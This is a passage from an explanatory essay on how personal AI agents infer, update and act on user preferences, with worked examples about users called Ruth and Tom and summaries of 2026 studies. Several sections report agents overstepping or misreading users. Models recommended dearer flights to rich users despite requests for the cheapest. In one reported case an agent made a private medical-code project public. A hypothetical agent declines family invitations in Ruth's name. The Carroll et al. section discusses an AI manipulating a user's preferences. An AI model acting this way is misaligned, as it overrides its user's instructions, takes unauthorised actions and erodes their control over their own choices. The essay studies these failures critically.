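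The stories also made achievement look more important than the students rated it. In the first study, achievement ranked second of the ten values in the texts but fifth in the questionnaire. Fischer and colleagues think this is because people tell stories about overcoming obstacles. Ruth's account of her life might well include her promotion and leave out the Thursday drives, which don't make a story.

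Counting words is crude because a word scores the same whether the writer is praising something or complaining about it. Fischer and colleagues also doubt that a questionnaire is the right standard. Language models can follow a story's meaning, and the one in Yun and colleagues' study did far better with ordinary chats. But a more recent experiment suggests that understanding the text better may not be enough.

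In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten questions meant to draw out concrete stories, then a few follow-ups based on the answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas between conflicting values, and OpenAI's GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

| What the prediction used | Score |
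|---|---|
| The whole interview | 0.400 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.392 |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 0.407 |

The interview made no reliable difference, and the results rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. Su and colleagues then had another model look for the cause. In 85% of the wrong predictions it checked, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. When it read the transcripts without knowing the answers, it found relevant evidence for about half of the dilemmas, but that evidence favoured the person's actual choice only 35% of the time. Predicting the majority's choice on those same dilemmas was right 48% of the time.

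This seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that two-hour interviews did improve predictions of people's survey answers. The most likely explanation is that an interview reveals more about how someone would answer a survey than about, say, whether they would report a friend for cheating. However, Su and colleagues used a small sample and wrote the dilemmas themselves, and no human checked the model's audit.

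They recommend asking people how they handled similar conflicts in the past. Four of their own questions, including one about a forced compromise, partly did this and did not help either. Such questions may have to relate very closely to the decision at hand. Ruth and most people who would turn Dana down would answer yes to "Is family important to you?" Asking "Is there anything between you and Dana that I should know about?" might prompt Ruth to mention the quarrel.

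Life stories are also short, so they could easily leave out the quarrel about the aunt. *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* (Hussain, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used interviews in which 1,408 people aged 55 to 64 recounted their lives from the age of 18. The transcripts average about 2,500 words, or about 60 words for each year of adult life.

### What wider access would add

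Some of these gaps exist because the agent has limited permissions, and an agent with access to everything would not have them.

| Further access | What it would add | What it would still miss | Whose privacy it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account and payslips | Income, rent, debts | What the cash paid for | Ruth's |
| Work account | The rule on train fares | Why she works so hard | Her employer's and colleagues' |
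| Her daughter's messages | Who ordered what | What the boots were for | Her daughter's |
| Location history | The Thursday trips to hospital | Whom she drives, and why | Ruth's and her neighbour's |
| A microphone at home | Calls with her sister | Thoughts she never voices | Everyone she talks to |

Brockell's case is the best argument for linking a person's accounts. Her searches, her silence and her announcement were spread across several companies, and an agent with access to all of them would have had little doubt about what had happened. It could have found the advertising setting and changed it for her, without her having to tell the advertisers anything more.

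She would, however, have had to trust whoever ran the agent with all of it. With Muse, that would mean Meta, which owns Facebook. Matz and colleagues warn that lenders, for example, could use such information to aim expensive payday loans at people who are short of money. They also point out that most people keep their income to themselves, and that fewer than 10% of online daters state it. An agent that works out a user's income has learned something the user may have left out on purpose.

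Much of the loss of privacy would also fall on people who never agreed to it. Ruth can decide to share her own bank statements, but the microphone would also record her sister, and her neighbour talking about his illness. Only the microphone has much chance of picking up the quarrel over the aunt, because Ruth still talks to her sister about it on the phone. But Sen and colleagues note that people behave differently on a platform when they think their privacy is at risk, and if Ruth's sister knew about the microphone, she might prefer to have that conversation on a walk.

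## Can an agent tell that someone has changed their mind?

Ruth's agent can read both of her refusals to Dana in full, but since writing them she has stopped putting work ahead of family. When an agent acts on a preference its user has given up, researchers call it a belief-update failure. How much Ruth's agent should guard against this depends partly on how often people change their minds.

### How often do preferences change?

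*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. About every two weeks, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as how much they liked spicy food, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated the same six again.

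Li and colleagues had complete ratings for 470 events that had taken place or were under way. They counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, the distance from neutral to the strongest liking. By that standard, 17.5% of events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The result depends heavily on how far a rating has to move to count.

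| Smallest move that counts | Events after which two to five preferences moved that far |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Some of these changes in ratings are probably noise, since a person can answer 4 one week and 5 the next without having changed their mind. If ratings changed just as often after a cancelled trip, the trips were not the cause. But the calculation leaves out cancelled plans, so it measures how often large shifts follow an event, not how often the event causes them. Participants also picked preferences they thought the event might affect, and their other preferences may change less. Nearly all participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

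The participants also forecast their own future ratings at every survey. Li and colleagues released these forecasts but did not report how accurate they were. The researchers suggest using the forecasts to test for projection bias, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present ones. If people have this bias, their forecasts should show less change than the ratings they later give.

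Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) found something similar over much longer periods in *The End of History Illusion*. They asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past decade, or would change in the next. People of all ages believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves, not on measured change. Suppose 40-year-olds remember changing by 5 points since they were 30, and 30-year-olds expect to change by 3 over the next decade. The 30-year-olds may be underestimating how much they will change, or the 40-year-olds may be exaggerating how much they have changed. Li and colleagues' data could avoid this problem because they contain real ratings to compare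 with the forecasts, though only over twelve weeks.

Until someone runs that test, an agent should treat "I'll always want an aisle seat" as good evidence of what the user wants now and weaker evidence of what they will want in five years.

### Values seem to change more slowly

Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025) write in *Human Values Across the Lifespan* that most reviews of research on values stress their stability over a lifetime. They analysed the Schwartz values of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 who had taken an online quiz to find out which Star Wars character they resembled. Older adults were more concerned with security, as in earlier research, which had found fairly small age trends in the broad groups of values.

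These are comparisons between people of different ages, so they can't separate the effects of growing older from those of growing up in a different decade. An average can also stay flat while individuals change a great deal. If half of all 40-year-olds came to care more about security and the other half less by the same amount, the average would not move. Gvirtz and colleagues cite other studies of how people's values respond to migration, parenthood, war and the 2008 financial crisis.

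Some changes are sudden. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) examines how patient Italians said they were before and after an earthquake in 2009. People interviewed in the weeks after the earthquake gave less weight to future rewards than those interviewed earlier that year. The affected group still reported low patience in 2011 and 2013. An agent that adjusted its profile of a person slightly with each new record could take months to reflect such a change.

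Moral preferences may be unstable, which *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler et al., 2024) raises as a problem for computational methods of eliciting them. If Ruth answers the same hard question differently in March and in April, she may have changed her mind, or she may have been close to undecided both times.

A preference can also change while the values behind it stay the same. Suppose Ruth believed last autumn that her team couldn't manage without her. In January she was in bed with flu for a fortnight, and the team managed well. She would now accept an invitation she would have refused in October. Her agent could have a perfect list of her values and still get her answer to Dana wrong.

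### Testing language models on changed preferences

Real email rarely shows when someone's preference changed, so Li and colleagues built a test around simulated users. A program sets the preferences of each of 360 users, and language models write roughly six months of the users' conversations with an AI assistant. Sometimes a life event changes two to five related preferences. The user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preferences, which may show in later conversations.

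One simulated user runs a restaurant. In September, after a breakup, she likes to be comforted with stories. A fire at the restaurant and a heritage award follow, and by late November she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks the assistant to boost her confidence. The model being tested must choose among five replies. The correct one gives her three steps for the next day, another tells the kind of story she used to like, and the other three use styles she has never preferred.

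In the main test, 25 models answered 4,245 such questions. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8% correct, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores could fall below chance because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five language models had all got wrong without the history.

If a model's mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% of them would match the outdated preference. All 25 models exceeded that, averaging 29.2%. They were also less accurate on changed preferences (25.1%) than on unchanged ones (27.9%).

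These differences are small, and the first comes mostly from one part of the test. Three language models wrote the conversations. In those written by OpenAI's o3, 38.2% of the wrong answers matched the outdated preference, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% for the other two. The tested models also did badly when nothing had changed, so they mostly struggled to work out what the user liked at all.

The evidence is stronger for two newer models, which Li and colleagues tested on 200 questions about changed preferences. The models read the full history, then only the relevant conversations, and then those conversations with one added sentence in which the user stated the change.

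| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: outdated | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations and the added sentence | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

With the full history, the outdated preference accounted for 41% of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes and 53% of Gemini 4 Argon's, far above the 25% expected if mistakes were spread evenly. Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. When the user stated the new preference outright, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11, but GPT-6 Astra was still wrong about half the time. Adding an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox also raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by nearly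 5 points, so part of its 11-point gain may be chance.

People can often infer the new preference. For 60 of the questions, three annotators were told the user's earlier preference and read what the user had said about the life event. At least two of the three chose the intended new preference on 87% of these questions. Their task was easier than the models' because they were given the relevant conversation and didn't have to find it. On the 42 questions where all three annotators chose the intended answer, the models were given the full history, and GPT-6 Astra scored 33% and Gemini 4 Argon 76%.

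The intended answers are still a language model's predictions of how a fire or a promotion changes someone, and real people are less predictable. An agent can also update too readily. Li and colleagues' human study suggests that an agent would usually be wrong if it assumed every new experience had transformed its user's tastes.

### Why search and memory tools did not help

Agents often handle a long history by searching or summarizing it. To test searching, Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten messages, chosen in several ways, and repeated the 2,484 questions about changed preferences. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5.

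| What the model read | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full history | 52.1% |
| The ten most recent messages | 42.8% |
| Ten messages found by keyword | 42.2% |
| Ten messages found by similarity of meaning | 40.3% to 40.6% |

The keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions. Picking messages at random would have found it for 22.1%.

In Ruth's case, a search prompted by Dana's invitation would find the two refusals but probably miss the best evidence that Ruth has changed, a January email to a colleague in which she wrote that she was amazed how well everyone had coped. Search is good at finding the last time someone talked about a subject, but what they said then is a poor guide if they have since changed their mind. In the test, too, searching pushed the models towards the outdated preference.

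Writing summaries did no better. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% using Mem0, a program that builds up memories as conversations arrive, and 19.3% using the full history. Li and colleagues also had the two newer models read the relevant conversations, write notes on the user and answer from the notes. They told the models to record any preference that had changed, and why. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 27.0% to 21.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon's from 58.0% to 42.0%. A model that misses a change in preference won't record it, and its notes may leave out the details it would need to detect the change later.

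### Acting on preferences that change

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can also turn what it knows into orders and bookings. It has 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences between them, and a user may gain, drop or modify a preference from one task to the next. The agent sees conversations and logs of browsing, orders and reviews, many of them irrelevant, and uses software tools to arrange deliveries, restaurant visits and travel.

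Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average score, 0.50 out of 1, when it could read the whole history. It succeeded in all four attempts on only about a third of the tasks. Its average fell to 0.45 when it relied on its own notes and 0.43 when it relied on search. Most other strong models also did worse with these tools, while several weaker ones did better, perhaps because they handled long histories poorly.

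The scores combine tasks that involve a changed preference with tasks that don't, so they can't show how much of the difficulty comes from change. Some of it clearly has another source, because even when Chen and colleagues gave the models a correct list of the user's preferences, the best model families averaged only 51% to 53%. The models often picked a popular or highly rated option over one that suited the user. They did worse on tasks where they had to notice that a fact was missing and ask or look for it. Claude models averaged 27% on these tasks, compared with 46% on the others.

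### Keeping a record of what no longer holds

A simple memory program replaces an old preference with the new one, or keeps both and leaves the agent to guess which is current. In *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a small language model instead reads the history and writes a list of claims about the user for the agent. Each claim comes with the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and a status. For Ruth, the list might look like this:

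| Claim | Evidence | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns down weekends away when work is busy | Two emails to Dana | Family invitations | Superseded |
| Is willing to leave work to her team | Email to a colleague in January | Time off | Active |
| Likes gardening videos | Viewing history | Everything | Retracted |

"Superseded" means a later preference has replaced the claim, while "retracted" means the user has asked the agent to stop using it. A retracted claim may still be true. Ruth may still love gardening videos but be tired of hearing about them from her agent.

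Lu and colleagues tested both with short invented histories, ten for each status. The memory recorded all ten retractions and nine or ten of the replacements. Two agents, running on large Qwen and DeepSeek models, then answered questions using the memory.

| Status of the old preference | Qwen agent correct | DeepSeek agent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Superseded | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Retracted | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

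Ten cases are few, but the gap is very large. One possible reason is that a user who replaces a preference gives the agent a new one to act on, while a user who retracts a preference leaves it with only a fact about them and an instruction to ignore that fact.

An agent that keeps a record of a retracted preference can check its own suggestions against it, which it couldn't do if it deleted the preference. In one test, the user had asked the agent to forget their love of modernist architecture and later wanted ideas for renovating a house. Three of the four possible answers brought modernism back in different words, and the agent used the record to reject all three. However, someone who asks an agent to forget something may expect it to delete the record.

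Old preferences can also become relevant again. If two of Ruth's colleagues resign, she may go back to working weekends. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that logs every change with the reason and evidence for it, so that an agent can look up an earlier version. In tests that also covered changing software, this memory improved results by only 1.5% on average.

### Three vegetarian dinners

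A label such as "superseded" is only as reliable as the inference behind it. Suppose Tom eats meat most days and orders dinner through an app that his agent can read. This week he ordered three vegetarian meals. He may have given up meat, he may have a vegetarian guest, or it may be a coincidence, since he has always ordered an occasional vegetarian meal.

Say that before this week the agent gave a change of mind a 10% chance, a guest 10%, and no change 80%. In either of the first two cases, each order would be vegetarian with probability 0.9, so the chance of three in a row is 0.9³ = 0.729. If nothing has changed, the probability per order is 0.2, and the chance of three is 0.2³ = 0.008. The agent multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance of three vegetarian orders, then divides each result by their total, 0.1522.

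| Explanation | Before | Chance of three vegetarian orders | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom has given up meat | 10% | 0.729 | 0.0729 | 48% |
| Tom has a vegetarian guest | 10% | 0.729 | 0.0729 | 48% |
| Nothing has changed | 80% | 0.008 | 0.0064 | 4% |

The agent can now be fairly sure that something is going on, but it has learned nothing about which of the first two explanations is right. Another ten vegetarian dinners wouldn't help, because both explanations predict them equally well.

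A different kind of evidence would help the agent tell whether Tom has a guest or has given up meat. Suppose the agent notices that all three orders were for two people. The probability of this is 0.8 if Tom has a guest and 0.1 otherwise. The chance of a guest rises to 88%, and the chance that Tom has given up meat falls to 11%.

The agent may not need to decide yet. If it is ordering tomorrow's dinner, a vegetarian meal suits both likely explanations, which call for different meals only once the guest goes home. Until then, it could record that Tom has been ordering vegetarian food since Monday for an unknown reason, but it would have to remember that the reason matters. Lu and colleagues tested agents on preferences that applied only when the user was with a partner, asking what the user would want alone. The Qwen agent was right in all ten cases, but the DeepSeek agent in only two.

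The calculation also assumes that, if nothing has changed, the three orders are independent. Perhaps Tom's usual restaurant was closed all week and the only other one nearby is vegetarian. The three orders would then count as one piece of evidence, with a probability of about 0.2 instead of 0.008, and "nothing has changed" would be the most likely explanation, at 52%. The list of explanations may also be incomplete. Tom might be giving up meat for Lent or recovering from a stomach bug, and the calculation gives no probability to explanations the agent hasn't thought of.

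The agent itself is another possible cause, if it has been recommending vegetarian restaurants. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes people who revise a view because of new evidence from people whose view drifts because a model keeps nudging them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that sharing feelings with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI again.

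### A lapse or a change of mind?

Suppose Tom really has given up meat. Two months later, at ten on a Wednesday night, he orders a burger. The order looks the same whether he has stopped wanting to be a vegetarian or still wants to be one and has slipped.

People can act against their values in predictable ways without changing those values. Suppose the burger is worth 6 to Tom while he eats it, and the vegetarian meal is worth 8 in health and a clear conscience, which he enjoys later. Like many people, Tom gives extra weight to the present, and he counts later benefits at half their value.

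| When Tom decides | Burger | Vegetarian meal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Sunday, for Wednesday | 3 | 4 | Vegetarian meal |
| On Wednesday night | 6 | 4 | Burger |

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) lists this among the ways preferences change, since time can alter a choice even when outcomes and information stay the same. By Thursday morning, Tom may again be planning a week without meat.

An agent could therefore check Tom's Sunday grocery order. If it is still vegetarian, the burger was more likely a lapse. If it now includes mince and sausages, he has probably changed his mind. The order isn't conclusive evidence, because people also buy vegetables that they hope to eat but may not.

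What Tom says afterwards is useful too, but choosing something can change how a person feels about it. *Constructive Alignment* describes research in which people came to value an option more after picking it, most often when their initial preference was weak. If Tom says on Thursday that being a vegetarian was never that important to him, he may have believed this before he ordered the burger, or come to believe it only afterwards.

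An agent can also make the opposite mistake of trusting a new resolution too much. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reviews evidence that people expect to follow through on intentions they later abandon. They concentrate on their plan and ignore how similar plans turned out. Observers tend to predict more accurately because they pay more attention to the past. An agent with years of Tom's orders is well placed to do this. If he has given up meat every January since 2019 and gone back to it by March, the agent should expect the same this year.

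Even if an agent expects Tom to eat a burger in March, that prediction is not a reason to order him one. The smart pantry that kept buying Doritos made the mistake of treating a prediction as a reason to buy.

### Which Tom should the agent serve?

In January Tom wants to stop eating meat, but one Wednesday night he wants a burger. An agent that treated every impulse as an instruction would help him break every resolution he made, and faster than he could alone. This is an objection to the view that the agent should do whatever Tom currently asks because he is an adult, he is the one who will eat the dinner, and he never asked the agent to protect him from his own choices.

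The agent has some reason to put Tom's resolution to avoid meat ahead of his cravings, because he thought about the resolution for longer. But people also make resolutions out of shame or to please a new partner, and these may be no more sincere than a craving. People also change. If the agent still refuses to order meat a year after Tom stopped caring about avoiding it, the agent is acting on a value he no longer holds.

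Adding up what Tom has wanted over the whole record would be a compromise, but it would give far too much weight to the past. Twenty years of eating meat would outweigh two months of vegetarianism, and the agent would miss a recent change of mind in anyone with a long record.

It seems more sensible to separate what the agent does on its own initiative from what it does when asked. When it plans the week's meals, it should follow Tom's latest considered decision, so the plan stays vegetarian. When Tom asks for a burger, it should order one without rewriting his profile. If he asked in January to be reminded of his resolution, the agent can remind him once and then do as he says. If he orders several burgers, or mince in the Sunday groceries, the agent has reason to check whether the resolution still stands.

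This helps with a mistake that Ruth's agent could easily make, though it doesn't settle cases where an agent has to act before anyone can tell a lapse from a change of mind. Suppose Ruth had told her agent in February that she wanted to see more of her family. From her record, the agent would still have reason to predict that she will cancel on Dana as soon as her boss calls, and it might think it kinder to decline now than to let Dana down later. That prediction could well be right, but if the agent declines, Ruth never gets the chance to prove it wrong.

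## What goes wrong when an agent trusts an incomplete profile?

Ruth's agent now has a profile of her. One entry, "usually declines family events, busy at work", is out of date, and others are only guesses. These entries do no harm until the agent acts on them. Researchers have recently begun to measure what happens when agents act on such profiles, and one of the largest studies is about money.

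### Wealthier users, dearer flights

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models shop for 32 invented users, all called Alex. The users differed in their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each of these had two settings, and every combination appeared once, so each of the 16 rich users had a poor counterpart who was otherwise the same. For each user, each model searched 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, priced from $91 to $883, and recommended five. The researchers compared the average price of the recommendations for rich and poor users making the same request. They did the same for health insurance and PhD programmes in computer science.

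Nobody told the models to consider wealth, but eight of the 13 recommended more expensive options to rich users in every area where their results were usable. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps overall between rich and poor users, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. Most of the difference came from recommending more expensive options to rich users. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, the recommended flights cost $85 more for rich users and $51 less for poor ones. For insurance, the figures were $172 more and $14 less.

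The agents learned about the user either by looking up profile entries or by reading an inbox of ten emails, two on each subject. These are the gaps in flight prices for three of the models, averaged over several kinds of request.

| What the agent could read | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole profile | $107 | $198 | $177 |
| Profile without job | $117 | $224 | $197 |
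| Profile without finances | −$11 | $4 | $17 |
| All ten emails | $23 | $59 | $91 |
| Any two emails | $68 | $248 | $175 |
| Email subject lines only | $1 | −$2 | −$1 |

The gap was wider when the agent could read only two emails than when it could read all ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, nearly always chose the emails about money. Wealth was easy to infer from these, since a rich user's tax email mentioned capital gains of $847,000 and a poor user's mentioned wages of $31,400. Still, few people who give an agent access to their email expect it to consult their tax return when it picks a flight.

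Removing the financial entries from the profile nearly eliminated the gap. Priyanshu and colleagues warn that this may not work in general, because an agent can infer wealth from other details. This part of the experiment couldn't test that, because each rich user looked identical to their poor double once the finances were hidden, so the gap had to shrink to almost nothing. A real person's job and address reveal much about their income, so hiding the income alone would probably help less.

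When users asked specifically for the cheapest flight, the gap between the average prices of flights recommended to rich and poor users fell to $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, recommended flights averaging $128 to poor users and $336 to rich ones. The paper's discussion mistakenly describes this $208 difference between the groups as the amount above the cheapest option, but the rich users' average was $245 above the cheapest flight. The models' responses rarely mentioned any trade-off between price and other factors. Asking for a flight "Under $200" brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

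The users were invented and either very rich or very poor, and each made only one request. The study also measured prices, not whether the users were better off. A rich user who just asks for a flight may well want a more comfortable one, so only the requests for the cheapest flight show an agent clearly acting against its user's wishes. An agent that reads about a user's finances also doesn't necessarily use that information. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% of trials, but its gap for flights was only $13.

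### Instruction or profile?

Suppose Ruth asks her agent for the cheapest train ticket to a friend's wedding. She bought a better seat on five of the six trips she paid for herself last year. An agent that trusted this record over her request would book the better seat.

But the record describes her trips in general, and Ruth seldom asks for the cheapest ticket unless she wants it. Suppose she takes 600 such trips, and wants the better seat on 500 of them and the cheapest ticket on 100. She asks for the cheapest ticket on 90 of the 100 trips when she wants it, and on five of the 500 when she doesn't, because she is typing in a hurry. She therefore means it in 90 of 95 requests, or about 95%. Before she asked, the agent should have put the chance that she wanted the cheapest ticket at only about 17%. People often give an explicit instruction because their wishes differ from what others would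 assume, and an agent that follows the profile instead will fail them on those occasions.

Wealth is an especially poor reason to override an instruction, because being able to pay for something is different from wanting to. Ruth may be saving to help her daughter with a deposit on a flat, a plan she has discussed only at the dinner table. If the agent books the better seat without comment, she may never find out there was a cheaper one.

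The best argument for using a profile to interpret an instruction is that people leave out what they expect the listener to know. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new memory system for ChatGPT in June 2026, gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". ChatGPT has to remember the camera to recommend a part that fits. A vegetarian who asks for meal ideas shouldn't have to mention being vegetarian every time. Someone who asks for the cheapest train to a wedding may also leave out that it has to arrive in time. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that some models take "cheapest" to mean the cheapest option that this user would be comfortable with. An executive's human assistant might interpret it the same way, and might be right.

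The camera and the diet are details the user would have added if asked, whereas the executive's assistant is changing the one thing the executive specified. Ruth's agent can use her profile to choose between two equally cheap tickets or to rule out a train that arrives too late. If it predicts that she would prefer the better seat, it can tell her what the seat costs and still book the ticket she asked for.

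### Private habits and professional tasks

Profiles can also affect unrelated tasks. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 105 invented cases. In each, an agent had to choose the settings for a software tool while its memory held several facts about the user's private life. One user, for example, likes to skim novels. When this user asks the agent to merge two large product catalogues, it may set the tool's error checking to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

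The cases combine five traits, including impatience, thrift and a tolerance for risk, with seven fields, such as healthcare, finance and law. In each case, the researchers identified the settings that mattered for safety, security, performance or legal compliance. They counted how many changed for the worse compared with the same model without memories. Across the eight models, memories unrelated to the trait made 5% to 12% of these settings worse, while memories that showed the trait made 38% to 83% of them worse.

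These figures are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because a language model had repeatedly revised the cases to make the effect as large as possible. Shared wording also explains part of the effect. Some of the memories used the same words as the settings, such as "quick", and when the researchers replaced them with memories written for other cases, 41% of the effect remained for GPT-5.4 and 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

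The same weakness exists in real tools. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 of them and flagged 608 whose settings seemed vulnerable. They produced the effect in 42 of 50 flagged tools, compared with 3 of 50 others. In one case, a user's relaxed attitude to risk led the agent to make a private software project public, exposing code covered by medical privacy law.

To find out why this happens, the researchers examined the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.3. The memories shifted this activity in the same direction as an explicit order, such as to be hasty or thrifty. When the researchers pushed the activity back, the model chose the right setting in 49 of 66 cases it had previously got wrong. The model apparently treats a fact about someone's private life much as it would treat an instruction.

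Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with unrelated memories. A separate filter removed all the misleading memories, but this was easy because the test kept private and professional life strictly apart. In 50 harder cases, the filter discarded 39% of the relevant memories and kept 10% of the irrelevant ones. One relevant memory was that the user follows the ethics of Peter Singer, a philosopher known for arguing against eating meat. A filter that misses the connection to diet will discard that memory when the user asks for a meal plan.

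### Whose newspapers does the agent cite?

Profiles can influence what an agent tells its user as well as what it does. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as who would win the Senate. For each question, the models always got the same ten search results: nine balanced between left, centre and right, and one article that made a false or conspiratorial claim. Only the agent's memory of the user changed, usually by a single sentence.

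Naming a publisher that the user liked to read had the largest effect, putting that publisher among the first three sources cited in 33 to 39 more answers out of every 100. Adding "The user identifies as a Republican" shifted the sources to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The equivalent sentence about a Democrat had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, perhaps because the models already favoured left-leaning sources. Telling the models that the user was a college professor or an estate agent, jobs in which people lean strongly towards one party, made no reliable difference. So agents partly follow a user's stated politics, but these models did not seem to infer a user's politics from a job.

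Another memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It shifted the sources to the right about as much as the Republican memory did. It also led Claude Opus 5.5 to cite the misleading article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%, while the three OpenAI models never cited it. A model can cite an article without endorsing it, and Hagar did not test whether the answers became less accurate. But a user who asks whether fraud is likely to decide an election would probably want the same evidence as everyone else, and might not notice that the agent had selected it to suit them.

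### How a profile confirms itself

Each refusal that Ruth's agent sends becomes part of the record behind her profile, so the error can grow over several invitations. Suppose the agent estimates the chance that she would decline a family invitation by adding one to her past refusals and dividing by the number of past invitations plus two, a standard way to avoid certainty when there is little evidence. If she has refused two invitations out of two, the estimate is 3/4, so the agent declines the next one for her. It then counts its own email as another refusal by Ruth, and the estimate rises to 4/5.

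| | Agent declines and counts its own replies | Agent declines but ignores its own replies | Ruth answers, and accepts each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| After round 1 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| After round 2 | 83% | 75% | 50% |
| After round 3 | 86% | 75% | 43% |

In the first column, three invitations make the agent more confident. If Ruth had answered them herself, her answers would have shown the agent that it was wrong.

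Purchases can have the same effect, even when the user makes the final choice. Suppose an agent thinks Ruth usually pays about $300 for a flight, so it shows her five flights between $250 and $350. She picks the cheapest, and her order history now contains a $250 flight, though she would have taken one at $120 if she had seen it. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models recommendation systems that work this way, repeatedly suggesting items, observing what people choose and retraining on the results.

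An agent could avoid the problems in the first column by labelling every record with who created it. If Ruth reads a refusal and approves it before it goes out, the agent can treat it as hers. Her silence afterwards is weak evidence, because she may never have seen the refusal. But even perfect labels wouldn't stop the agent's actions from affecting Ruth and other people. After three more refusals, Dana may stop inviting Ruth. After missing several family weekends, Ruth may get used to staying at home and no longer want to go.

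### Preferences an agent can change

If that happens, the profile has become accurate because the agent acted on it. An agent that tries only to satisfy Ruth's current preferences would now be doing its job perfectly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem mathematically. They let the person's way of rating outcomes change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. If R₀ is how the person rates things at the start, R₁ how they rate them one step later, and a₀, a₁ and so on are the AI's actions, then satisfying current preferences means making this total as large as possible:

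R₀(a₀) + R₁(a₁) + R₂(a₂) + …

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing one would make him want to see more. He rates the first one −100, using his original preferences, and each later one 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him three conspiracy theories scores 100 in total, so an AI that maximizes the total would show them to him. The AI is rewarded for making Bob easier to please.

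Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, including these four, and find serious problems with all of them.

| Which preferences the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's current ones, at every step | The AI gains by changing them, as with Bob |
| The ones the person had at the start | The AI may stop people from changing their minds, or push them into a life they come to hate |
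| The ones the person ends up with | Any manipulation is acceptable if the person approves of it afterwards |
| All the ones the person could have, acting only if each favours it at least as much as doing nothing | Often the AI can do nothing at all |

They also don't find a general solution in making the AI plan less far ahead. An AI that considers only the next moment has no reason to spend time changing someone's tastes, but it may still show them clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later.

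Their examples are deliberately simple and don't show that any personal agent manipulates its user this way. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to increase clicks over time come close to the case in the table's first row. Ruth's agent could end up there without such training, by declining invitations based on two old emails. The table suggests that the agent should be especially careful about actions that remove Ruth's chances to choose differently, whichever version of her it is trying to serve. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that acceptable compromises exist, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

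### What ChatGPT remembered

If a profile can mislead an agent and then reinforce its own errors, someone has to be able to correct it, most obviously the user. But users have written very little of their own profiles. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their data using the right of access in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. ChatGPT had stored 2,050 memories about 65 of the donors, who had asked for only 84 of them (4%). The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed a few.

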